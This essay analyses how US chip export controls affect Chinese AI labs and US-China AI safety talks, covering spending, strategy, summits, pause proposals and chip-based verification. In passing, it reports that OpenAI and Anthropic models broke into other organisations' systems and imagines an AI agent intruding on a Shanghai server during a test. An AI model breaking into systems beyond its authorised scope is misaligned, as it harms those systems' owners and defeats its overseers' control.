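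Liang also described what giving up might look like. According to The Low Down, he said that if technical progress stopped, DeepSeek would put everything into selling access to its models, which he thought could support a listed company. DeepSeek has moved a little in that direction. Some investors have pressed it to find more ways to charge users, and it is strengthening its teams for agents, AI tools that carry out long tasks with little supervision. But a research lab would want good programming agents anyway, since they can speed up its own work.

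The round was small by American standards. Outlook Business' *China’s AI Start-Up DeepSeek Closes $7.4 Bn Funding Round* compares it with Anthropic's $65 billion round and OpenAI's $122 billion round, which were about 9 and 16 times as large. The article also cites an analyst at Ankura China Advisors, who says DeepSeek has no reason to match American computing budgets while it can't buy American hardware. If he is right, we can't infer much about a Chinese lab's ambition from a small budget.

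### Spending at the large companies

China's three largest AI investors have sharply increased their capital spending: Tencent (The Straits Times, *Tencent says new US chip curbs won’t hurt cloud revenue*), Alibaba (饶, 2026, *云业务利润倍增、千问百亿投入，阿里Q3资本开支504.77亿*) and ByteDance (The Straits Times, 2026, *ByteDance gets $37.6b loan, Asia’s second-largest in 2026*).

| Company | Capital spending | Comparison |
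| --- | --- | --- |
| Tencent | 81.4 billion yuan in July–September 2026 | About 79 billion yuan in all of 2025 |
| Alibaba | 50.5 billion yuan in July–September 2026 | Up 60% in a year, but down from 67.8 billion in the previous quarter |
| ByteDance | Up to $70 billion under consideration for 2026 | More than double the 2025 total |

The companies are accepting lower profits or more debt to pay for this. ByteDance arranged a $29.6 billion loan. Its net profit for the first half of 2026 fell slightly to $20 billion, although revenue grew around 30%, according to The Information's *ByteDance’s First-Half Profit Drops to $20 Billion, Weighed Down by AI Spending*. Alibaba's operations and investments used 34.5 billion yuan more cash than they brought in during the September quarter.

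These figures show that the companies have not given up on AI, but they are weaker evidence that the companies are still trying to build frontier models, since a company that only wanted to run chatbots and rent out servers would also build data centres. Alibaba attributed some of its spending increase to more expensive chip components and to ordinary processors for running agents.

The models the companies train are better evidence. ByteDance is reportedly pretraining a model with up to 10 trillion parameters, about the size of Anthropic's largest, according to etnet's *【ＡＩ】傳張一鳴揚言字節AI最快2029年追平OpenAI與Anthropic* (2026). Alibaba's division for models and AI applications lost 10.5 billion yuan in the September quarter, three times as much as a year earlier. The company attributed the loss to higher spending on AI capabilities and the cost of serving its Qwen app. Tencent has released a major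 version of its Hunyuan model about every two months in 2026 and says it is spending more to find out how intelligent its models can become, according to 凤凰网科技.

All of this spending came before the November rule. Three days after BIS released the rule, Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said the company might lower its long-term computing power target and its investment plan. In September, Alibaba had announced a goal of more than 20 gigawatts of data-centre capacity by 2032, according to The Straits Times' *Alibaba tops revenue estimates on AI cloud growth*. This is the clearest case of a Chinese company considering scaling back its plans after new controls.

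But Wu blamed changes in governments' policies on computing power and did not say that Alibaba could no longer compete. He kept the 2030 target of $100 billion in cloud revenue from outside customers and expects Alibaba's heaviest investment in 2027 and the first half of 2028. Tencent also plans to keep investing in compute until 2028, according to Caixin's *腾讯投入AI拉低利润 算力投入持续至2028年* (2026).

### Researchers and labs that might leave

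Most Chinese-born AI researchers who were working at American institutions in 2019 were still there in 2025. Qian adds that people of Chinese origin made up 35.7% of the top AI researchers in the United States in 2025, and concludes that talent flows only from China to the United States. She treats well-known returnees such as Yang Zhilin of Moonshot and Yao Shunyu of Tencent as exceptions.

The researchers in the 2019 group left China before the chip controls began, so their leaving was not a response to the controls, although these numbers are often read as a judgment on Chinese labs. Few of them return, and the difference in pay may be enough to explain this. A rise in departures from Chinese labs would be evidence of resignation, but so far there is only a warning from the Shanghai investor who told Hindustan Times that engineers might follow the computing power abroad.

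Some developers seem to have stopped building models. At the Shanghai conference in July 2026, Alvin Wang Graylin saw far fewer models than the hundred or more on show a year earlier, and he describes consolidation as well advanced. Graylin and colleagues do not name the developers that dropped out or say how many had trained a frontier model.

Liang expects more companies to drop out, mostly for reasons unrelated to the Americans. He thinks too many Chinese companies build models because they expect high profits, and that they may stop when the profits turn out to be ordinary. Three or four serious competitors would then remain, and they would gain staff and chips as the others gave up.

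The warnings since November are mostly about labs that might fail despite wanting to continue. If Moonshot or MiniMax ran out of chips and then money, outsiders would see the lab stop frontier training, just as they would if its founder had lost hope.

Tencent could more easily retreat from developing frontier models. Its chief strategy officer, James Mitchell, said the November rule would not affect its cloud business, which mainly runs finished models. *Alibaba and Tencent put their faith in Chinese chips* (Ganglani, 2026) reports that these models can now run on a "surprisingly limited number" of Chinese chips. Tencent's WorkBuddy, an AI tool for office work, already has more than 10 million daily users. If applications keep growing while the next Hunyuan model is delayed, Tencent might gradually invest less in frontier models without anyone deciding to abandon them.

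### The case for waiting

So far, the leading Chinese labs have behaved in a way that looks more like patience than resignation. The patient view is that the chip shortage will end, that AGI is far enough away or will come gradually enough for latecomers to matter, and that a lab that survives the shortage can still build it. Patient and resigned labs both accept being behind today, but a patient lab also invests in things that will be useful only later.

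Wu expects Chinese chips to be in short supply in 2027 and 2028, with supply expanding afterwards, according to the Hong Kong news site HK01. Alibaba is already training its next Qwen model on T-Head's chips. Martin Lau of Tencent said the November rule "sets everyone back in China", but he too expects Chinese suppliers to catch up. Liang also hopes to train the largest models on Huawei chips in 2027 or 2028.

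Zhang Yiming, ByteDance's founder, reportedly told AI staff in the autumn of 2026 that the company could compete with OpenAI and Anthropic but would not catch up until 2029 or 2030 at the earliest. He had earlier urged staff to think long term and delay gratification, and not to use other companies' outputs for a brief rise in the rankings. These remarks come second-hand from unnamed people. Zhang was most concerned that ByteDance had less pretraining data than its foreign rivals, a different weakness from the one Lau and Wu named.

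ByteDance's building plans fit his timetable. The company is in early talks about adding 5 to 6 gigawatts of data-centre capacity in Ulanqab, a city in Inner Mongolia, and wants to take over the sites in early 2028. The total cost could reach 960 billion yuan, according to Ekonomim's *TikTok’un sahibi ByteDance’tan Çin’de dev yatırım*. If each H100 needs about 1.4 kilowatts including cooling (an assumed figure), the smaller plan could power:

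5,000,000 kilowatts ÷ 1.4 ≈ 3.6 million H100s

In April, ChinaTalk estimated all the compute available to China at 2.8 million. Chinese chips do less work per kilowatt, so the site would provide less than this calculation suggests. The talks are also at an early stage and may fail. Still, a company that expected the shortage to continue would have little use for so much electricity.

Liang is patient because he thinks AGI has no critical point. If he is right, there is no date after which a trailing lab's work becomes pointless. He also sees no ceiling yet to what larger language models can do, in China or in America. ChinaTalk remarks that his researchers rarely work overtime and that he does not sound like someone racing against time. It adds that a follower has an interest in hoping the race is far from over. The belief that AGI has no critical point was also convenient for Liang because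 he needed his investors to accept a five-year wait.

After the Shanghai conference, Graylin called scarcity "a managed condition rather than a crisis". He thought labs had reorganised their work around it so thoroughly that tighter controls would now achieve less.

But the labs had managed partly by training on Nvidia's Blackwell chips in other countries. Paul Triolo, writing in the same collection, expected Chinese developers to have more access to advanced Nvidia hardware abroad. Four months later, Washington restricted this kind of access. Graylin's description may still fit Alibaba or Tencent, but probably not a lab that depends on rented chips and has no other business.

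How reasonable it is to wait also depends on when AGI comes. Suppose a Chinese lab expects to draw level at the end of 2030, four years from now, and the chance that someone else reaches AGI first is the same every year. The chance that the contest is still open when the lab catches up is then:

| Yearly chance of AGI | Chance of no AGI by the end of 2030 |
| --- | --- |
| 5% | 0.95⁴ ≈ 81% |
| 15% | 0.85⁴ ≈ 52% |
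| 30% | 0.70⁴ ≈ 24% |

Two founders could therefore agree about the chips and disagree completely about whether to wait.

### If AI speeds up AI research

Patience is hardest to defend if AI soon does much of the research needed to improve AI. Liang doesn't dismiss this possibility, and he told investors that DeepSeek already needs AI's help to build AGI.

He plans to use the same effect himself. He said the first purpose of DeepSeek's next model is to help the company develop the version after it faster. He wants to solve continual learning before other parts of AGI for the same reason. The plan could work if a slightly weaker model speeds up research almost as much as the best one and DeepSeek has enough chips to test the ideas the model generates.

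A simple example shows how much depends on the chips. Suppose an American lab makes one year of progress each year, and a Chinese lab is eight months of progress behind. Once its shortage eases, the Chinese lab moves 25% faster because it can copy methods that already work. It catches up in:

(8 ÷ 12) ÷ 0.25 ≈ 2.7 years

Now suppose AI doubles the American lab's speed to 2. The Chinese lab has fewer chips for testing new ideas, so AI raises its speed only from 1.25 to 1.75. The Chinese lab is moving faster than ever, but each year it falls behind by another quarter of a year's progress. Waiting for better chips helps only if they arrive before AI speeds up the American lab, or if enough arrive to give the Chinese lab an equal boost.

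Patience could still make sense if the new research methods spread quickly, if the speed-up soon ran into limits such as the time experiments take, or if reaching AGI second is still valuable. DeepSeek could reach AGI years after an American company, as long as that company or the US government did not use the lead to stop it. A government that feared this would have much less reason to wait.

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, doubts that self-improving AI will change the world quickly. In ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, he discusses an OpenAI experiment in which three engineers built a software product without writing any code by hand. For a time they spent every Friday cleaning up the AI's poor work, and their main job became designing the conditions in which AI agents worked. Ding argues that repeating such changes across a whole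 economy or army will take a long time.

This argument is good for the wider economy but weaker for AI labs, which have only a few thousand staff each, know the tools better than anyone and have the strongest reasons to reorganise. Research could speed up inside two or three companies while most of the economy carried on as before, and that would be enough to leave a patient Chinese lab behind.

### Wide use as the goal

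A country that mainly wants useful AI in its factories and offices has less to fear from reaching AGI second. Graylin reports that Chinese labs define AGI as "smart enough to do human work" and regard it as one long-term goal among several. By that definition, the number of jobs AI does is a natural measure of success, and a model that arrives a year later at a tenth of the price might do more jobs than the first one.

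The government's AI Plus programme follows this logic. The State Council set it out in August 2025, and in December eight ministries issued a plan for manufacturing, with targets for individual production processes in industries such as shipbuilding, steel and textiles. These details come from the Rajawali Foundation Institute for Asia's *Q&A with Hao Chen, co-author of "China's Diffusion-Forward AI Strategy"*. Chen, a research fellow at the Harvard institute, regards diffusion, the spread of a technology through an economy and society, as the real goal of the contest. He says diffusion needs factories willing to try new machines, local governments that push them, and investors who pay for applications, none of which the best language model provides.

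Low prices are another part of the strategy. In 2026 DeepSeek made a 75% discount on V4 Pro permanent. According to The Decoder, the model's output tokens then cost about one thirty-fifth as much as those of OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

Ding's historical research offers a reason to care more about diffusion than about being first. In more than ten cases, he found that general-purpose technologies, which many industries can use, took decades to spread. Electricity, for example, changed armies slowly, mostly through communications, transport and logistics rather than spectacular weapons. If AI follows this pattern, a seven-month lead at the frontier will have little effect on national power.

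Ding, however, describes a Chinese "diffusion deficit" and points out that the share of Chinese businesses using cloud computing is half the American share. Chen is more optimistic because he looks at manufacturing, where China has dense supplier networks and fierce price competition. Both may be right, since a country can be quick to put robots in large factories and slow to change how small firms keep their records. Qian warns that people often mistake Chinese policy documents for achievements.

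### Preference or necessity

Chinese officials might favour wide use of AI because they value it more than frontier development, or because the chip shortage has put the frontier out of reach. Local officials' incentives support the first explanation. According to Graylin, regional leaders are judged on jobs, growth in business and tax revenue, innovation, and social stability. A frontier lab might count as innovation, but only a few cities have one, while a mayor anywhere can get credit for a factory that uses AI. These incentives would exist even if China had all the chips it wanted, and they help explain why Beijing could turn down the H200.

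The timing supports the second explanation. AI Plus came almost three years after the first broad chip controls. Chen himself says the controls gave Chinese companies an acute sense of urgency, because they had either already lost or had to build their own chips and software. Liang similarly attributed China's cost advantage to necessity, saying that American companies don't develop the ability to save because they don't have to.

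China's strongest developers haven't settled for the more modest goal of wide use either. DeepSeek puts AGI before its products, and Zhang wants ByteDance's models to match the world's best. When Moonshot became more efficient, it used the savings to build a larger model. ByteDance is the most informative case. It has more money and more rented compute than its Chinese rivals, and it has chosen to train a model about as large as Anthropic's biggest. Wide use therefore looks like a real aim for the government but largely a stopgap for the leading labs until they have the means to do more.

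The two goals also overlap. Chen doesn't see AGI and diffusion as alternatives, and he calls advances in frontier models perhaps the most important influence on diffusion. Humanoid robots, for instance, can't yet do much in factories because today's models are poor at judging distances and anticipating how objects will move. Graylin thinks the software and training for robots are the part of the industry most exposed to limits on compute. A government that wanted only productive factories would still want better models and more chips, so a government's efforts to get them don't prove that it wants to reach AGI first.

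Government plans and company statements from before the October 2022 chip controls would help to separate preference from necessity. If they already put industrial use ahead of leading the world in research, the controls can't have created that preference. If they promised leadership in research and later ones quietly dropped that goal, necessity becomes a more likely explanation.

The change in Beijing's thinking may predate October 2022, though. Kristy Loke, writing with Graylin, traces it to 2018, when the United States imposed sanctions on the Chinese telecommunications company ZTE. Within weeks Xi Jinping told leading scientists that China's core technologies could not be "obtained, bought, or begged for". A fair comparison would therefore need to include plans from before 2018. Even that comparison would be complicated by the launch of ChatGPT in late 2022, which gave every government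 new reasons to reconsider its aims.

If Chinese chips become plentiful around 2028, as Wu expects, how the labs use them will be a better test. If training runs then grow as fast as the chip supply, that would mean the shortage had been holding the labs back.

Alibaba may provide an earlier hint when it revises its investment plan. If it gets fewer chips than it expected, it will have to choose between training Qwen and serving cloud customers. Wu kept the revenue target, which gives Alibaba a strong reason to choose the customers, so protecting Qwen's training would be good evidence that it still wants to compete at the frontier.

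## Whether falling behind makes joint risk reduction more attractive

A country that expects to lose a race has a reason to want everyone to slow down. If China can't build AGI first, it gives up little by accepting an agreement that limits both sides, and it lowers the risk of a disaster in an American lab. By this reasoning, chip controls should make Beijing more willing to negotiate. But controls may also destroy the trust that an agreement needs. A government that has just lost access to chips may regard a proposal for joint safety rules as another attempt to hold it back.

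Export controls could lower the trust a follower needs to accept an agreement while also reducing the trust it has. In the worked example earlier, taking away the follower's 5% chance of winning lowers the trust it needs from about 45% to 36%. Controls would then make an agreement easier only if they reduced the follower's actual trust by less than nine percentage points.

### From Geneva to Mythos

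American and Chinese officials held their first intergovernmental talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024, 19 months after the first broad chip controls. According to Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?*, the Americans mainly raised the misuse of AI, including by China, while the Chinese criticised US restrictions on their AI industry. Some Americans complained privately that China had sent mostly diplomats and general policy officials, who did not seriously discuss the risks of frontier models. A few months later the US organised a meeting of national AI safety institutes in San Francisco and did not invite China.

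That November the two presidents agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. But a second round of AI talks never reached the agenda after Trump returned to office, according to Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026). Geopolitechs describes the Trump administration as cold towards the idea and says that for most of the following year the two governments mainly negotiated about chips and compute. The long gap is therefore weak evidence about how much Beijing wanted to talk.

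Claude Mythos seems to have revived American interest in joint risk reduction. Anthropic introduced the model in April 2026, said the model had found thousands of serious, previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers, and withheld it from the public. On 24 April a US Treasury official said AI would be on the agenda when Trump visited Beijing. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who led on AI for the American side, spoke of "a step change in the power of one large language model" over the previous month, almost certainly referring to Mythos.

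Geopolitechs thinks Washington's interest in limits on AI grew more urgent because the American lead was small. Amodei had estimated that Chinese models were six to 12 months behind Mythos. If Chinese labs would soon have something similar, restricting access to American models alone would not keep such abilities from criminals and terrorists. Safety reviews would also delay American releases, so Washington would want Chinese labs to accept reviews too.

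### Two summits and a promised dialogue

Trump and Xi agreed to start a government dialogue on AI when they met in Beijing in mid-May 2026. Officials said little in public about chips. During the visit, Reuters reported approvals for Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 H200 chips each. The US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, said chip controls were not a major topic. Trump first said the H200 had not come up, then said it had.

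The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, supports pacing, which means deliberately slowing frontier development. Its report *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) describes what each side indicated it wanted before Xi's return visit in September. Bessent wanted to keep powerful models away from terrorists and other non-state actors. Washington also suggested that labs in both countries police themselves and share information to prevent AI-linked cyberattacks.

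Around the start of September, the Chinese state broadcaster CCTV published a post that many observers took as Beijing's conditions. In it, CCTV asked both sides to distinguish real security threats from technological competition, and asked Washington to prove that any rules would bind American companies too. CCTV also mentioned joint testing, and possibly regulation, of capabilities that could cause serious harm.

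If Washington accepted that most model training is ordinary competition rather than a threat, it would be harder to justify broad controls on compute. The demand for equal treatment may be easier to meet, and the Center for American Progress thinks Washington has mostly met it already. The US government forced Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models off the market for weeks and persuaded OpenAI to limit the release of another model. But its framework for reviewing models is secret, so Chinese officials can't check how strictly Washington applies it.

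Officials discussed AI again during trade consultations just before the summit, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). When Xi's visit ended on 25 September, the White House announced a channel for communicating about AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). China's Foreign Ministry confirmed both, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*.

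The hotline announcement gave no start date and did not define which incidents would justify using the hotline or what each side would tell the other, according to the Greek technology site InfoCom (*ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ*, 2026). If an American company's AI agent broke into a server in Shanghai during a test, Washington might see it as a matter for the company and Beijing might see it as an attack. A hotline is most useful if the two sides have settled such questions beforehand.

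Both governments described a dialogue about risks and benefits, but neither mentioned slowing development. Reports of the summit mention tariffs and rare earths but no change to the chip controls. The Business Times' *US chip curbs force Xi Jinping to weigh response before Trump summit* (2026) describes a tacit understanding behind the trade truce, under which Washington would hold off on new technology restrictions and China would keep exporting critical minerals to the United States.

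### What the remote-access rule did to the talks

In early November Bessent told the National Committee on US–China Relations that he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. He also said they were setting up the channel so each could promptly warn the other of serious incidents, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026).

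Within a week, the Commerce Department released the rule on rented compute. NDTV Profit's *China Threatens Countermeasures After US Shuts Its 'Rent-A-Chip' Loophole* reports that the Treasury and the National Security Council directed it to do so. Global Times' *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China's access to AI chips* cites a Politico report that Bessent himself pushed the rule through. The same official was therefore both leading the safety talks and tightening the restrictions that Chinese officials complained about most.

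China's Foreign Ministry called the rule "typical economic coercion" and said it went against the two sides' common understandings, Xinhua reported (2026). The Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures but asked Washington to resolve differences through dialogue, according to The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions*. Neither ministry threatened in its statement to abandon the AI talks. US officials had also complained for months that Chinese rare-earth magnets were arriving too slowly and in smaller quantities than promised.

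The rule took effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. Xi said the two countries should coordinate to prevent AI security risks and keep AI under human control. Bessent later said the leaders had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI and that AI should not carry out major military actions on its own, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

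China's account of the meeting included a promise of more cooperation on AI but did not mention chips, as Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* points out. The White House had not yet published its own account, so reports of the military commitment relied on Bessent's word. In a speech at the Asia-Pacific summit, Trump said the United States opposed any "globalist" regulation of AI, according to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA*.

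There appears to be no public confirmation that the exchange due by November took place. On 18 November newspapers still described it as expected, and the next day Veja reported that the details of the incident channel would be settled in the coming days. Officials may have met privately, or the meeting may have been postponed to December, when Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami. Any delay may not be due to the rule, because the two sides had left many practical questions open.

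The rule did not end the talks, at least in the first few days. Alicia García Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, suggests a reason in NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*. She thinks Beijing blames divisions within the administration for the new curbs, which makes its relationship with Trump more valuable. But if officials around Trump can overturn an understanding, Beijing also has reason to doubt that an agreement with him will last. General pledges require little trust, but an incident channel requires more because using it means admitting one's own failures to a rival.

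### Who connected limits with losing

In May, Bessent said the United States could discuss AI with China because "we are in the lead". According to Fudan University's analysis of the summit, he described the Chinese as substantially behind and said the American lead was why they were interested in guardrails.

None of the Chinese officials, scholars or conference participants in these accounts made that connection. The Fudan researchers stressed how narrow the gap had become. Geopolitechs reports that some Chinese observers believe nearly the opposite of what Bessent said. They think Washington seeks negotiations when its lead is small and relies on pressure when its lead is overwhelming. By that logic, China should expect more restrictions and fewer talks if it falls further behind.

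The lack of Chinese statements is weak evidence, since a government that expected to lose would be unlikely to say so while bargaining. The timing of Beijing's public statements is more informative. If expecting to lose made Beijing want limits, it should have spoken more favorably about them as its prospects got worse. In July, when GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 had made the gap look small, Xi said AI must always remain under human control. He said almost the same thing in November, after the new rule. Beijing also agreed to the dialogue six months before it lost access to rented compute.

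Fear of an accident would explain this steadiness better. The Center for American Progress suggests that the Communist Party is confident it can control Chinese labs but worries that an American company, under pressure from competitors and investors, will rush out a model that nobody can control. This is a guess about what officials think, but they did have reason to worry, because OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed in July that their models had broken into other organisations' systems. Being behind adds to this fear because someone else then has the most dangerous models, but the fear does not depend on whether the gap is six months or 12.

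### What Chinese participants asked for in Shanghai

At the World AI Conference in July 2026, the request Alvin Wang Graylin heard most often from Chinese participants was for Washington to remove companies from its sanctions, export-control and risk lists. Alibaba and Tencent were lobbying against designations they considered unjustified, while Huawei had accepted that its own was permanent. Participants also wanted access to TSMC's factories, which they thought would be easier to get than the most advanced chipmaking machines.

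Their safety proposals were less ambitious but fairly specific. Graylin and colleagues report that several people independently supported an international standard for safety testing, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, the United Nations' nuclear watchdog. China and the United States might use the same tests and accept each other's results, so a model that passed in Shanghai would not need retesting in Washington.

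A session on AGI cooperation produced the most practical idea, a common vocabulary for incidents. Both sides would use the same incident categories and reporting format, and agree how serious an incident must be before one side warns the other. This could supply many of the definitions that the September agreement left out. The precedent was the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union, which expected to remain enemies but wanted their navies to avoid collisions and misunderstandings.

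None of these proposals would slow frontier development in either country, and taking companies off the lists could speed it up in China. They look more like requests from a competitor that wants better conditions than from one that has given up on winning. Graylin grants that sceptics are right about Beijing's motives, but he still recommends removing a few non-sensitive companies from the lists as a trial, because Washington could check whether China kept its commitments and could reverse the step.

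Shared testing would also need an independent Chinese tester. Paul Triolo thinks Shanghai AI Laboratory may have the strongest technical skills for this work, but it also develops its own models. He found little public evidence that the laboratory could require Alibaba or DeepSeek to hand over a model before release.

Graylin and Triolo disagree somewhat about which dangers Chinese participants take seriously. Graylin found that regulators still mainly want to control information and that labs rarely make loss of control a priority, so he expects proposals about criminals and biological or cyber weapons to do better than proposals about loss of control. Triolo noticed growing attention to loss of control and called Xi's remarks on safety groundbreaking. They may have been talking to different people, since Triolo concentrated on safety institutes while Graylin described labs and regulators.

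Participants told Graylin they were willing to cooperate but doubted that the United States would honour an agreement. Four months later, the United States issued the rule that China says broke an understanding between the two countries' leaders.

### Whether scarce compute means fewer safety tests

Several people at the conference argued that chip controls make Chinese AI less safe because a lab short of chips will cut corners on testing. They said that if the United States really cared about safety, it would supply more compute.

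Running tests takes little compute compared with training. Suppose a lab gives DeepSeek-V4-Pro 100,000 long tasks and the model processes a million tokens on each (both assumed figures). At two operations per active parameter, the tests take:

100,000 × 1,000,000 × 2 × 49 billion ≈ 9.8 × 10²¹ operations

That is about a thousandth of the model's estimated pretraining compute. Generating answers uses chips less efficiently than training does, but even at a tenth of the efficiency, the tests would take about 1% as much chip time as pretraining.

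The argument is stronger for safety research, which can require training several versions of a model to see which behaves better, and so competes directly with capability research for compute. Scarcity also makes delay harder for a lab to accept. A lab that must release a model to raise its next round of funding has little reason to spend an extra month looking for faults, even if the tests take little compute.

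More chips might not lead to more testing. Graylin reports that Chinese labs generally treat safety as following government rules, not as a research priority of their own. The American incidents also show that plentiful compute does not ensure safety. To use chips to improve safety, Washington would have to make testing a condition of supplying them. Those who made the argument also had an obvious interest in getting more chips.

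### Chinese replies to a pause

On 4 June 2026 Anthropic published *When AI Builds Itself*, which argued that the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier development. It envisioned well-resourced labs in several countries stopping together, under conditions each could verify. Less than two weeks later, university researchers in Shanghai replied in Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026).

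They first questioned Anthropic's motives. The company had filed confidentially to go public three days before it published the proposal, and a reputation for safety could raise its valuation. It also released Fable 5 five days after the proposal and was reportedly helping an American intelligence agency with offensive cyber operations. These facts make Anthropic a poor judge of a pause that would affect its competitors, but they don't show that a pause would be a bad idea.

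The reply also relays analysts' concern that a pause would raise barriers for newcomers and preserve Anthropic's advantage. A competitor that is behind but still hopes to catch up would naturally object to this, so the concern counts against the idea that falling behind makes limits attractive. A competitor that had given up on winning would mind much less if a pause preserved the current ranking.

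The researchers also doubted that anyone could verify a pause. They wrote that labs can train models secretly in private data centres, and that thousands of start-ups, universities and open-source developers work on AI. The number of developers is a weak objection for frontier models, because very few have enough chips to train one. The chip shortage makes verification easier in this respect, since inspectors would need to watch fewer large sites in China. Secret training is a more serious problem, because inspectors might find a large data centre easily but still not know whether it was training a new model or serving an old one.

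Chinese experts in unofficial meetings with Americans raised other difficulties with joint risk reduction, according to Geopolitechs. They said a thorough inspection would require access to a model's weights, code and training data, which could expose commercial or government secrets, while a promise without inspection would be hard to verify. Some worried that a later Congress or president would abandon a deal and use China's concessions as evidence against it. Some Chinese observers also argued that Americans who truly feared frontier AI would regulate their own companies before racing ahead.

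Chinese readers don't automatically dismiss Western warnings as attempts to contain China. AI Frontiers' *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* (2026) examined 61 Chinese articles about four Western works on advanced AI, including Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology*. In 85% of the articles, the writers took no position on the works' arguments. Only 43% of the articles mentioned US-China competition, although all four works discuss it at length.

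Chinese editors often removed the passages most likely to cause suspicion, which makes this evidence less reassuring. One financial news site translated nearly all of Amodei's essay but left out the paragraph in which he calls the Communist Party a threat. Chinese officials who read the original would see a warning about AI combined with a case for keeping chips from China.

### Checking limits through chips

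Chips could in principle help both sides verify an agreement. At 40% of its peak 16-bit speed, an H100 does about 10²¹ operations in 30 days, so a training run of 10²⁶ operations would need about 100,000 H100s for a month. If each chip kept a tamper-resistant record of how long it had run and with which other chips, an inspector could detect such a run without seeing the model or its data.

The inspected country would have to trust the chips, and China already suspects American ones. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoors in its H20 chip, which would let someone secretly track the chip or control it remotely. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for location tracking in exported chips. Nvidia denied that the H20 had any backdoors. The US government later required H200s to pass through the United States for testing, which raised Chinese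 concerns about tampering, according to Fudan University.

A device that reports on a training run could look like a backdoor to the country that has to use it. Adding such features to chips to enforce export controls would make those features harder to use later for arms control. Jeffrey Ding warns in ChinAI that tighter chip controls will undermine cooperation, especially if on-chip verification becomes useful, although he grants that the controls might still be worth it.

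The controls also encourage Chinese labs to stop using American chips, which makes those chips less useful for verification. A monitoring system built into Nvidia's chips would miss everything that runs on Huawei's. Washington would then have to trust a mechanism in Chinese chips, or both sides would have to design one that each could inspect.

### Whether a larger American lead would help

Dario Amodei argues that American companies can safely slow down only by as much as they are ahead. In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he therefore wants democracies to keep the largest possible lead over autocracies to give themselves "breathing room". Anthropic's May paper, *2028: Two scenarios for global AI leadership*, argues similarly for tighter chip controls and, according to Ding, also expresses hope for successful engagement with China on AI safety.

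The arithmetic mostly supports Amodei. Suppose the United States is seven months ahead and cuts its speed of progress in half, while China continues at full speed. China draws level after:

7 ÷ (1 − 0.5) = 14 months

If American labs slowed to half speed, Chinese labs would take 24 months to close a 12-month lead. This calculation probably understates the time available, because Chinese labs would have fewer new American methods to copy. If that slowed them to three quarters of their previous speed, a seven-month lead would last 28 months. A larger lead gives more time, but the present lead may allow more slowing than Amodei suggests.

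Qian accepts that the United States is ahead but doubts it will ever use the lead to slow down. When people in Washington told her they wanted to be further ahead before slowing down, she asked how far would be enough, and nobody had a clear answer. She says whatever the tests show, people find another reason to worry, such as China's talent, electricity or data. They often cite China's total electricity generation, although industry consumes almost two-thirds of it and power can't replace missing chips.

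Qian's evidence from Washington is a handful of conversations, but the policy record fits it. The US government has repeatedly tightened the controls while American models stayed ahead, without naming a lead at which it would stop. The best counterexample is from the summer of 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic paused some training while they improved their safeguards, so Americans evidently will slow down briefly without a larger lead. Supporters of Amodei's approach could answer Qian by stating in advance how many months of lead would be enough and how much they would then slow down. Amodei does not do this in the passages she quotes.

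Ding rejects several premises of Anthropic's paper. He doubts that transformative AI will arrive within two years, and notes that Amodei's expected date moved from 2026 or 2027 to 2028. That shift is a reason not to base policy on one short timeline, though it doesn't show that such AI is far away. If it takes longer to arrive, the damage that export controls do to cooperation matters more.

Ding also doubts that a large American lead makes AI safer, and quotes Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman in support. But the passage he quotes is about how the number of competing teams affects safety, not the size of the lead. His point about lost cooperation is stronger, because in Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model, extra enmity can cancel the benefit of a longer lead.

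Bessent said on 8 September that the United States can't pause "because the Chinese won't pause." He may be right about what China would do by default, since no Chinese official appears to have offered a pause and the Fudan researchers thought no state would willingly limit its own capabilities. But the Center for American Progress points out that his argument assumes China would refuse to cooperate, so a Chinese offer to pause might undermine it. Beijing could also use the same argument to justify not pausing.

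Bessent's remark is also hard to reconcile with his claim in May that China was substantially behind. If the lead is seven months, a three-month pause would leave the United States about four months ahead even if China did not pause. His argument makes sense if the pause is long, or if he thinks the lead is much shorter than he says.

A larger lead might also let Washington offer chips in return for limits that both sides could verify. The Fudan researchers call chips the most easily verified test of both sides' sincerity in the AI talks. In the week of the Shenzhen summit, Trump suggested that China might be able to buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips in two or three years, once they were no longer the most advanced. But Beijing has already turned down the H20 and the H200, partly because Washington could withdraw them later. Beijing would value an offer of chips more if it came with a guarantee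 of continued supply, which any American president would find difficult to give.
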